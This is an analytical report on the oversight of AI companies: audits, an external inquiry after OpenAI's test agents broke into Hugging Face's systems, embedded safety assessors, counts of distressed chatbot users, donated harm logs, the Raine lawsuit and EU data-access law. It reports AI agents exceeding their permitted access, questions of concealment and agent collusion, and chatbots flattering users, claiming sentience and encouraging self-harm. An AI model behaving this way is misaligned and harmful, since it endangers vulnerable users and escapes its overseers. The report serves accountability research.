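The company also writes the first description of its own risks. X acknowledged that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but it referred mostly to images made elsewhere and brought to its platform. At the time, X was under investigation over sexual images made by its own chatbot, Grok. An auditor is supposed to check that a company has identified its risks diligently, and the New York Times' count of Grok's images would be more useful for that than X's description. OpenAI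 will have to describe ChatGPT's risks in the same way when these rules start to apply to it in January 2027.

Compliance and safety differ even more in New York. An employer can comply with Local Law 144 while posting a terrible impact ratio, and can violate it by using a perfectly fair tool without an audit. These audits can still be valuable because they create records and make somebody responsible for them. But a company that describes itself as independently audited has shown only what the relevant law required it to show.

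### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No law required an outside inquiry, and California's SB 53 did not even require OpenAI to report the breach. OpenAI invited investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Goyal and colleagues describe the resulting investigation as the only external one.

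The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data. They had agreed on seven questions:

- which models were involved;
- what instructions the agents had received;
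- what they did, and in what order;
- what reasoning they wrote down;
- whether they had tried to conceal their actions;
- whether they had worked together;
- whether the test itself had contributed, a question that OpenAI asked them to add.

The agreement excluded some questions that a regulator would probably ask first. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by the Redwood investigator (Greenblatt, 2026), lists among the exclusions how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had gone, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

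The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Deactivating a model is a sensible precaution after a breach, but it meant that the investigators had to work from records. They had to ask OpenAI for those records because they couldn't search its systems themselves.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators could state whether they thought a redaction had removed something important, and they wrote that none had, except where noted. OpenAI also limited them to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' written reasoning. Their private report to the company contained more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others.

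METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records, and estimated that it had used about $400,000 worth. Few organisations could have paid for this themselves, so an investigator who fell out with OpenAI would have struggled to do the same work.

A group that hopes a company will invite it back has some of the same incentives as one that hopes for another fee. METR is unusually frank about this. It acknowledges in its report that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that its investigators knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but it stands by its conclusions on the seven questions.

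### What critics and investigators made of the terms

Members of Congress objected to the limits. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data from only a limited period, and whether it had refused METR and Redwood anything they requested. METR's report partly answers these questions. OpenAI chose the dates, and after the investigators pointed out gaps, it supplied a much fuller set of records for that period. The inquiry did not cover related events before and after it.

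Representative Casar's office (2026) asked OpenAI to release its logs. OpenAI did not release them and replied by citing the METR and Redwood report, among other documents. Casar called the reply insufficient. A company can thus use a narrow inquiry to answer a much broader demand, even when the investigators have clearly stated its limits.

One commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted to the LessWrong forum blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and wanted the law to require it if the companies refused.

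The investigators had a much higher opinion of the exercise, and METR wrote that it set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had let independent researchers in while its own investigation was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted records, and let them talk in detail with nine of its researchers. If the investigators had refused the terms, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's account.

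According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and submit the most serious to deeper investigation. The proposal included asking whether an incident was part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour had arisen in training, but the agreement with OpenAI left out both questions.

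The critics and the investigators mostly compare the inquiry with different alternatives. It was clearly better than no outside inquiry, and its findings on the seven questions deserve more trust than a company's own account would. But it gives no evidence that OpenAI's safeguards are now adequate, because the investigators had agreed not to examine that.

### The dismissal of three researchers

Invited investigators depend on employees to explain the records and point out what is missing from them. This dependence made OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, especially important. The company confirmed the firings in October 2026.

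ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was part of his job and that the company had not explained what was wrong with how he did it. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term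 corporate interests.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Only Korbak's account directly connects a dismissal to METR, and it concerns his own case. Both sides could also be partly right, since an employee whose job is to talk to an investigator could break a confidentiality rule while doing it. An independent review of the messages might settle the question, but nobody outside the dispute has published one.

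The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, it has not said publicly what kind of contact with an investigator would get someone fired, so a cautious employee may decide to say as little as possible.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Later that month, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers.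 The delay is harder to justify for a finding that nobody could exploit, such as a weakness in the company's own tests.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI said that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work with its internal material to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception in its models. OpenAI approves each member of the team, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most capable ones it examines.

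In return, Transluce will see material that outside evaluators have generally not had, and its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so.

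NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee outside an approved list approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about OpenAI would therefore have to let the company know that they wanted to talk, which few are likely to do after the October dismissals.

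Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people not on the list.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a voluntary step with credible partners, but thinks it falls well short of what Altman promised. He also doubts that Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is really doing an assessment, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but a supplier that helps improve a product is in a poor position to judge it.

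### Who should choose, pay and publish?

The table compares the arrangements by who makes each decision.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sets the questions | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HireVue's audit | HireVue | HireVue | HireVue | A report, after signing a non-disclosure agreement |
| Local Law 144 | Employer or toolmaker | Employer or toolmaker | The city | A summary, if the employer considers itself covered |
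| DSA, Article 37 | The online service | The online service | EU law | The audit, without confidential information |
| Hugging Face inquiry | OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI supplied computing | OpenAI and the investigators | A report, subject to redaction |
| Transluce's pilot | OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI supplies computing | OpenAI and Transluce | A report on released models, subject to redaction |

In every row of the table, the audited company chooses or approves the auditor. Under accreditation, it could still choose, but only from auditors approved by an official body. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in finance, health, food and other fields, and found accreditation wherever the audited party both selected and paid an outside auditor. Accreditation can keep out incompetent firms, and the others risk losing their licence if they do poor work. But Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was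 licensed, so somebody also has to check the auditors' work. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and firms subject to its inspections have produced better audits than firms it couldn't inspect.

Requiring companies to change auditors regularly is a less certain remedy. A new auditor may catch what the previous one had stopped noticing, but will need time to learn a complicated system.

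Better evidence supports having someone other than the company choose and pay the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested this over two years with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory hired its own pollution auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings repeated. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. The auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

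Raji and colleagues cite the trial as evidence for pooled funding. But it changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the common fund would have achieved without random assignment and repeat readings. Repeat readings are also easier to arrange for chimney emissions than for a chatbot's behavior. A second auditor could recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio from the same data and should get the same number. But two competent teams could honestly disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, and there is no agreed measurement to settle the question.

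A regulator that assigns auditors must also be competent. New York's agency had trouble recognising violations at companies it had already examined, so there is little reason to think it would have picked excellent auditors. Assigning auditors would be especially difficult for the most advanced models, because few organisations have the necessary skills and several of them already work with the companies they would assess. A government could also favour auditors who share its politics. A levy on AI companies, distributed by a body independent of both the companies and ministers, would reduce these problems, though training enough people would take years.

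Duties to publish could start much sooner. Companies could be required to disclose every audit they commission, including its scope, who paid, what data the auditor requested and what the company refused. This would have shown immediately how narrow HireVue's audit was, and it would stop a company from hiring five auditors and publishing only the most favourable report. Transluce already plans to disclose voluntarily which of its requests are refused. The duty would have to apply to a clearly defined list of companies, as it does under the DSA, because Local Law 144 shows that companies can avoid such a duty when they decide for themselves whether they are covered.

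Placing evaluators inside laboratories addresses a different problem, which is that independent outsiders often can't see enough. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who have deep access, with a larger number of outside auditors, who have more independence. That trade-off exists largely because companies grant access as a favour and can withdraw it. Investigators with a legal right to enter and demand records don't need to stay on good terms with the company.

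The National Transportation Safety Board has such powers and still relies on manufacturers' engineers to help it understand what went wrong. American law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fear a frank report. Companies might be more candid with a similar board for AI if the same rule applied, but people suing over a death could not then use the board's conclusions in court.

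## What do records of real conversations with chatbots show?

Stored conversations show what a chatbot wrote to its actual users, what they had told it beforehand and how they replied, whereas audits mostly show what it writes to testers. Companies hold nearly all of these logs. The public learns about a few of them when a company publishes figures, users agree to share what they wrote, or lawyers quote the conversations in court.

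### What companies count

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so these shares correspond to at least 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

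It is hard to tell from a weekly share how many people are affected over a year. If 0.15% of users are in danger each week, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are always the same users, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if they are a completely different group each week. OpenAI could narrow this range by following accounts over time, but outsiders can't.

There is also no earlier figure for comparison. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report in Khaleej Times, describes a period when some users were having delusional conversations that lasted for weeks or months. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. They had not yet begun to search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so the company didn't know how large the problem was, even though it had the logs.

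OpenAI has since given more information about its safeguards than about its users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million but did not update the three shares. If the share with signs of suicidal planning or intent were still 0.15%, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. But OpenAI had warned that its estimates might "change materially", so applying an old share to a new number of users is risky.

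In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. OpenAI introduced them because a request can look harmless unless the reader knows what the same person wrote in an earlier conversation. OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 39% in its tests of suicide and self-harm cases that spread over several conversations, but it gave no new figures for how common such cases are. Counts made by software that reads each conversation separately will miss some of the people the summaries are meant to identify.

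OpenAI's first report on teenagers, in October 2026, measured how long they spent on ChatGPT. They averaged under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). An average this low can still include a small share of very heavy users. With a hypothetical ten million teenage users, 2% would be 200,000 people.

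OpenAI also reported that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared. The company presented this as a sign that its measures were working. But many of those conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway, and the figure doesn't show how many. OpenAI could find out by withholding the reminder from a random sample of long conversations and comparing the two groups.

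### How a classifier produces a percentage

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so companies use a classifier, which is software that sorts text into categories. Staff write a definition of, say, suicidal intent, and a model scores how well each message or conversation matches it. Scores above a cutoff chosen by the staff are flagged. A lower cutoff catches more people in danger but also flags more people who are not. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

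When real cases are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them. If 0.15% of users are at risk, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will raise about seven false alarms for every real case it catches.

| Out of one million users | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

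Only 1,425 of the 11,410 flags are correct, or about one in eight. The classifier flags 95% of the people who are at risk and only 1% of those who are not, but the second group is more than 600 times larger, so most of the flags come from it.

Whether one correct flag in eight is good enough depends on how the company responds to a flag. Showing a crisis line number to seven people who don't need it does little harm, but sending the police to their homes could do a lot.

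The flagged share, 1.14%, is far above the true one, but a company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct it:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

With the numbers above, this gives (1.141% − 1%) ÷ (95% − 1%), or 0.15%. But a small error in the false alarm rate changes the corrected result a lot. If the company believed the rate was 0.9%, it would calculate a true share of 0.26%, and if it believed the rate was 1.1%, it would get 0.04%. To tell these rates apart, it would have to check thousands of ordinary conversations by hand.

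OpenAI didn't publish its classifier's error rates or cutoff, or say whether it had corrected the 0.15% for false alarms. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the real figure is higher or lower, because the classifier may have missed people who hint at suicide without naming it and may have wrongly counted novelists and worried friends. Outsiders also can't apply a different definition to the same conversations, which matters because experts disagree about difficult cases. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular replies were acceptable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

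Researchers can remove most false alarms by reading every flagged message. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 to search 391,562 messages from the conversations of people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them. Two of the researchers then read every message that the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. The team had set a high cutoff for flagging to avoid false alarms, which meant missing more real cases. The number of missed cases is unknown.

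In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of a broader category of conversations with its chatbot, Claude. As Moore and colleagues note, the company estimated that 2.9% of conversations were "affective", meaning people wanted emotional support, advice or companionship. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. The study started from about 4.5 million conversations on consumer accounts. Anthropic's software summarised them, grouped similar ones and described each group, so staff could study patterns without reading private chats.

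Anthropic's 2.9% is nearly twenty times OpenAI's 0.15%, but this doesn't mean that Claude's users are more distressed. Anthropic counted conversations, not people, and its category includes requests for advice on handling a difficult colleague. Its method is also better suited to common topics than to rare dangers. To protect privacy, the software discards groups that contain too few people, so it could miss a new kind of harm that at first affects only a few.

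Companies occasionally give outsiders more access. For an evaluation published in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how real users talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Transluce used it to make its simulated users more realistic in more than 50,000 test conversations with 77 versions of AI models. It found that newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis but sometimes still had trouble with stories and role-play about suicide. Using information about real users makes the test more believable, although the results are still about simulated people.

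The Center for Humane Technology, an American group that campaigns for safer technology, says such partnerships are one-off arrangements and that researchers need inside contacts to get them.

### Conversations that anyone can download

Researchers who don't want to depend on a company can use public collections of conversations. The best known is WildChat, which Wenting Zhao and colleagues released in 2024. They put a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models on Hugging Face. Anyone could use it without an account if they agreed to let the researchers record and publish the conversation. The researchers collected about a million conversations from roughly 200,000 internet addresses between April 2023 and May 2024.

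The Center for Humane Technology calls WildChat a repository of donated logs and warns that nobody can be sure where the data came from or why people gave it. This is slightly unfair, because Zhao and colleagues documented their method, and users presumably took part to get free access to a chatbot. But the Center is right that we can't be sure who the users were. The chatbot didn't ask their age, and one internet address may belong to a whole family or to one of several devices that a single person used.

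Software developers are probably overrepresented in WildChat, because Hugging Face mainly serves them. A chatbot that needs no account also attracts people who want to write things they wouldn't put under their own name. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the amount of toxic material. Russia and China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, supplied more conversations than any country except the United States. Researchers therefore can't assume that conversations about suicide, sex or computer code are as common in ChatGPT as in WildChat.

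The conversations also average about two and a half exchanges, too few to show how a chatbot's behaviour changes over weeks with the same person. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to delusional users, makes the related criticism that general collections miss subjects and emotional dynamics that appear in vulnerable people's conversations.

The models in WildChat are also old. A larger release in 2025 added newer ones, but no collection from that year could include GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model in May 2026. WildChat can show that GPT-4 gave a certain reply in 2023, but it is poor evidence of what ChatGPT would write today.

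WildChat is still valuable because anyone can read the same conversations. If one group reports that 3% of WildChat conversations show loneliness, another can download them, apply a stricter definition and publish a different figure. Nobody outside OpenAI can recheck the company's 0.15% figure this way. Testers can also borrow real users' wording from WildChat for their simulated users.

### Logs donated by people who were harmed

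Researchers can study harm itself by asking the people affected for their chat histories, a method called data donation. Moore and colleagues recruited people between September 2025 and January 2026 through a survey and the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. They obtained usable logs from 19 people, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. Reporters had already investigated some of the cases and corroborated the events described in them.

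These logs are much larger than WildChat's. The 19 people had 4,761 conversations, an average of about 250 each. The median conversation had 14 messages but the mean was 82, which implies that a few were extremely long. In nine of the logs, the conversations covered pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and in nine they covered whether the AI was sentient.

In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise represented itself as sentient. In 37.5% of its messages it attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas, telling one person that an insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". After messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, it discouraged self-harm or referred the person to help 56.4% of the time and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. The paper mostly reports that the chatbot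 encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, but one passage inconsistently gives 17%.

Like other collections of volunteered reports, these logs can't be used to estimate rates among chatbot users in general. Someone whom a chatbot's careful reply persuaded to call a friend would have had no reason to join a support group or donate a log, so the study would tend to miss the chatbot's successes. The researchers also left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the study can't show how common delusions are among people harmed by chatbots, even though all 19 of its users had them.

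The number of messages can also make the findings seem more precise than they are. Nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people reveal a great deal about those people, but other users might be quite different. Only four gave their age, and they were between 30 and 55, so the study provides little evidence about teenagers.

The logs can show the order of events, which a survey or a single screenshot can't. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a romantic message from either side. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romantic talk may keep people chatting, but also that people who are already absorbed may both chat for longer and turn romantic.

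It is also unclear which of these patterns are specific to harmful conversations. The researchers classed more than 70% of the chatbot's messages as sycophantic, but their definition includes restating what the user has said to show understanding, which therapists also do. ChatGPT may do this just as often with people who come to no harm. To find out, researchers would need logs from similar people who chatted for just as long and stayed well, but such people have less reason to volunteer. Until someone collects those logs, the study is best read as a list of patterns to look for in a larger and more representative set.

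### A legal right to one's own records

People in the EU and Britain are entitled to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them, not just the data it lets them download. This right comes from Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept after leaving the EU. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used it to investigate how Uber pays its drivers.

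The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requests data on drivers' behalf. They combined the records of 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 disorganised files for each driver. The files included the fare each passenger had paid, which drivers could no longer see in the app. The files had no trip numbers, so the researchers matched fares to payments by their times. They could not do this for about a year of trips from February 2022, because the fare field had stopped showing what passengers paid.

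Uber used to keep a fixed 25% of each fare. In 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing", which sets the fare and the driver's pay separately for every trip. Uber has said that its share remained stable, and the mean did stay at 25%. But the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. The mean stayed lower because Uber lost money on other trips. Shares of 3%, 28%, 29%, 30% and 35%, for example, have a mean of 25% and a median of 29%. A company's average can be accurate and still differ from what most people experience, which is a good reason to be careful with OpenAI's figure of 15 minutes a day.

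The size of the fall in hourly pay depends on whether time spent waiting for a job counts as work. If it does, as an employment tribunal decided, average hourly pay after inflation fell 14%, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. By Uber's definition, which leaves out waiting time, it fell 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. These figures are before fuel, insurance and maintenance costs. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour in the second.

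Binns and colleagues point out that their volunteers were a tiny part of a workforce of about 100,000 and may have had more problems with Uber than other drivers. Comparing the same drivers before and after the change removes some of this bias, since a driver who was always badly paid appears in both years. Some bias remains because Uber supplied the records after dynamic pricing began, when drivers who had lost money had the most reason to ask for their data. The study also can't separate the effects of the new pricing from those of other changes, such as an increase in the number of drivers. The finding about Uber's share is firmer than the one about hourly pay, because a varying share was part of the new system.

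A group of chatbot users could try the same thing. Their requests might produce years of conversations and, in principle, labels the company had attached to them, such as a flag for suicidal intent. Researchers could then compare the same people's conversations before and after a new model arrived, much as Binns and colleagues did with dynamic pricing.

But chat logs would be much harder to share safely. The Uber researchers could remove names and replace driver numbers with codes, but a chat log may describe an illness, an affair or a sister's divorce in enough detail to identify everyone involved. Volunteers would again select themselves, though the EU's separate route for researchers under the Digital Services Act could avoid that problem. The GDPR doesn't cover people who have died, so bereaved relatives may have to get the logs from the person's phone or through a lawsuit.

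### The Raine case

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in late 2024 and later wrote to it about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. In the *First Amended Complaint* in their lawsuit, his parents accuse OpenAI of negligence, designing a defective product and failing to warn about its dangers.

According to Fortune (2025), the complaint counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam, 1,275 by ChatGPT, and 377 messages that OpenAI's systems flagged for self-harm. The first two numbers don't by themselves show that the chatbot raised the subject six times as often as he did, though they have been widely repeated as evidence of that. ChatGPT's replies are usually longer than its users' messages. A reply that names a suicide prevention line also mentions suicide, so ChatGPT's total combines warnings with anything that encouraged Adam.

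The flags are more revealing, because they show how a company's classifier scored one person's conversations. PPC Land reports that 181 of the 377 flags had a confidence score above 50% and only 23 had one above 90%. A system that acted only on scores above 90% would have taken no action on 94% of the flags. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had this information and that no safeguard ended the conversations or directed him to human help. The scores support the first claim, since OpenAI's software produced them, but they don't show whether any employee saw the flags.

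OpenAI counters that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. A lawyer for the family told PolitiFact that ChatGPT had also told Adam he did not owe his parents his survival, and had offered to write a suicide note. These accounts can both be true, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line and undermine that advice in other messages. Neither side's total shows which replies affected Adam.

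OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the quoted excerpts lack context, but does not suggest they are false. The excerpts are therefore strong evidence that ChatGPT sent these replies to a teenager who had told it he was thinking about suicide, which a simulated account could not have established. They don't show how typical the replies were, even of his own conversations.

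In December 2025 OpenAI said that the family wanted only part of the sealed transcripts kept secret, and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision. Making more of the transcripts public would help with the dispute over context, because readers could check whether a disturbing reply came after a request for fiction, whether the warnings became rarer over the months, and whether Adam's messages grew more desperate after particular replies.

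Even a complete transcript wouldn't show what he would have done if ChatGPT had answered differently or had never discussed the subject with him. The earlier risk factors that OpenAI cites don't rule out that the chatbot contributed, since a bad reply may most affect a person already at risk. Under California law, a defendant's conduct generally has to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. A jury may have to decide this about one person without the kind of comparison a scientist would want.

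More conversations will probably become public through lawsuits. In early 2026 a California court combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers said they would file more. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits filed in October by eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs. The eight states share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the complaints shouldn't be counted as eight independent investigations.

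Courts can also force a company to hand over ordinary conversations. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, chosen at random and stripped of identifying details. Researchers could use a sample like that to estimate how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in distress. But the lawyers requested the conversations to look for copied news articles, and a confidentiality order prevents them from sharing the sample with researchers.

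## What legal right do researchers have to company data?

A court can order OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, but researchers can't compel companies to share data, so for years they depended on whatever companies chose to offer. Twitter, now X, let academics collect posts in bulk through a free research interface. Meta ran CrowdTangle, a tool for following how posts spread on its networks. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter withdrew its free interface in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024.

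Researchers had no legal claim to either tool, so they could do little but complain. In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) now gives them a legal claim to company data, but only from services that the European Commission has designated as very large.

### The two routes in Article 40

Article 40 has one route for data that anyone can see on a service and another for data that only the company holds. The table draws on the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025).

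| | Paragraph 12 | Paragraph 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whatever is publicly accessible on the service, such as posts, in real time where technically possible | Non-public data |
| Whom researchers ask | The company | A national regulator |
| Who qualifies | Researchers with or without a university post | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Duty to publish results free of charge | No | Yes |
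| In effect since | 2023 | 29 October 2025 |

On both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask only for what they need. They must also be studying "systemic risks" in the EU, which include illegal content, damage to fundamental rights or elections, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. Under paragraph 4, they can also study whether a company's measures against those risks work.

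The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets out the detailed rules for paragraph 4. It gives examples of data researchers might request, including what individual users saw, how they reacted, records of changes to moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives different groups of users different versions of a product. If OpenAI ran such a test on its reminders to take a break, a researcher could ask for the results.

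However, neither the DSA nor the regulation defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that companies take advantage of this by taking the word to mean only anonymised, aggregated figures in predefined datasets. Such figures would be of very little use to a researcher studying how a chatbot's tone changed over a month of conversations with one person.

### From application to data

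Suppose a team at a Spanish university wants to know how often a video platform recommends posts about self-harm to teenagers. The team can't see other people's recommendations, so it would need to request the data under paragraph 4.

The team would start with the platform's data catalogue, a public description of the data it holds, which every designated company has to publish. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called these catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial in a lecture summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Researchers may request data that a catalogue doesn't list, but the team may have to guess what the platform records and ask for it without knowing whether it exists.

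The team then applies through an online portal run by the Commission. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator, lists seven things that each researcher has to demonstrate:

- affiliation with a research organisation;
- independence from commercial interests;
- disclosure of who is funding the research;
- the ability to keep the data secure and confidential;
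- that the data and the period requested are necessary and proportionate;
- that the research concerns systemic risks in the EU or measures against them;
- a commitment to publish the results free of charge.

The Spanish team may apply to the regulator in Spain or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base, but only the second can decide. For most of the largest services that country is Ireland, so a Spanish regulator's assessment would usually be an opinion for the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, to consider.

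If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request", a legal demand for the data. The request sets the deadline for giving access, the date access ends, and the conditions. The company might send the data to the researchers, or the regulator might require the researchers to analyse it in a secure computing environment where they can't copy the data out. The regulator also publishes a summary of the request on the portal, so other researchers can see which applications have succeeded.

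The company can ask the regulator to amend the request on two grounds. It can argue that it doesn't have access to the data, for instance because the data is encrypted. Or it can argue that giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. A commercial interest in secrecy does not automatically justify refusal, according to the regulation's preamble, but it may justify stricter conditions.

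If the regulator rejects the objection, the company can propose mediation at its own expense. The regulator doesn't have to take part, either side can end the talks, and the regulator's decision stands if mediation fails. The company can also go to court at any point. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note by the law firm Matheson, advises that a company that believes a researcher isn't entitled to any data may need to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, which sets tight deadlines.

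| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides on the application | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| Company objects | 15 days |
| Regulator rules on the objection | 15 days |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Mediation begins | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

These limits add up to 145 working days and 30 calendar days, so a company that uses every step can keep the Spanish team waiting for nearly eight months without breaking any rule or going to court. Its products may have changed a good deal by then.

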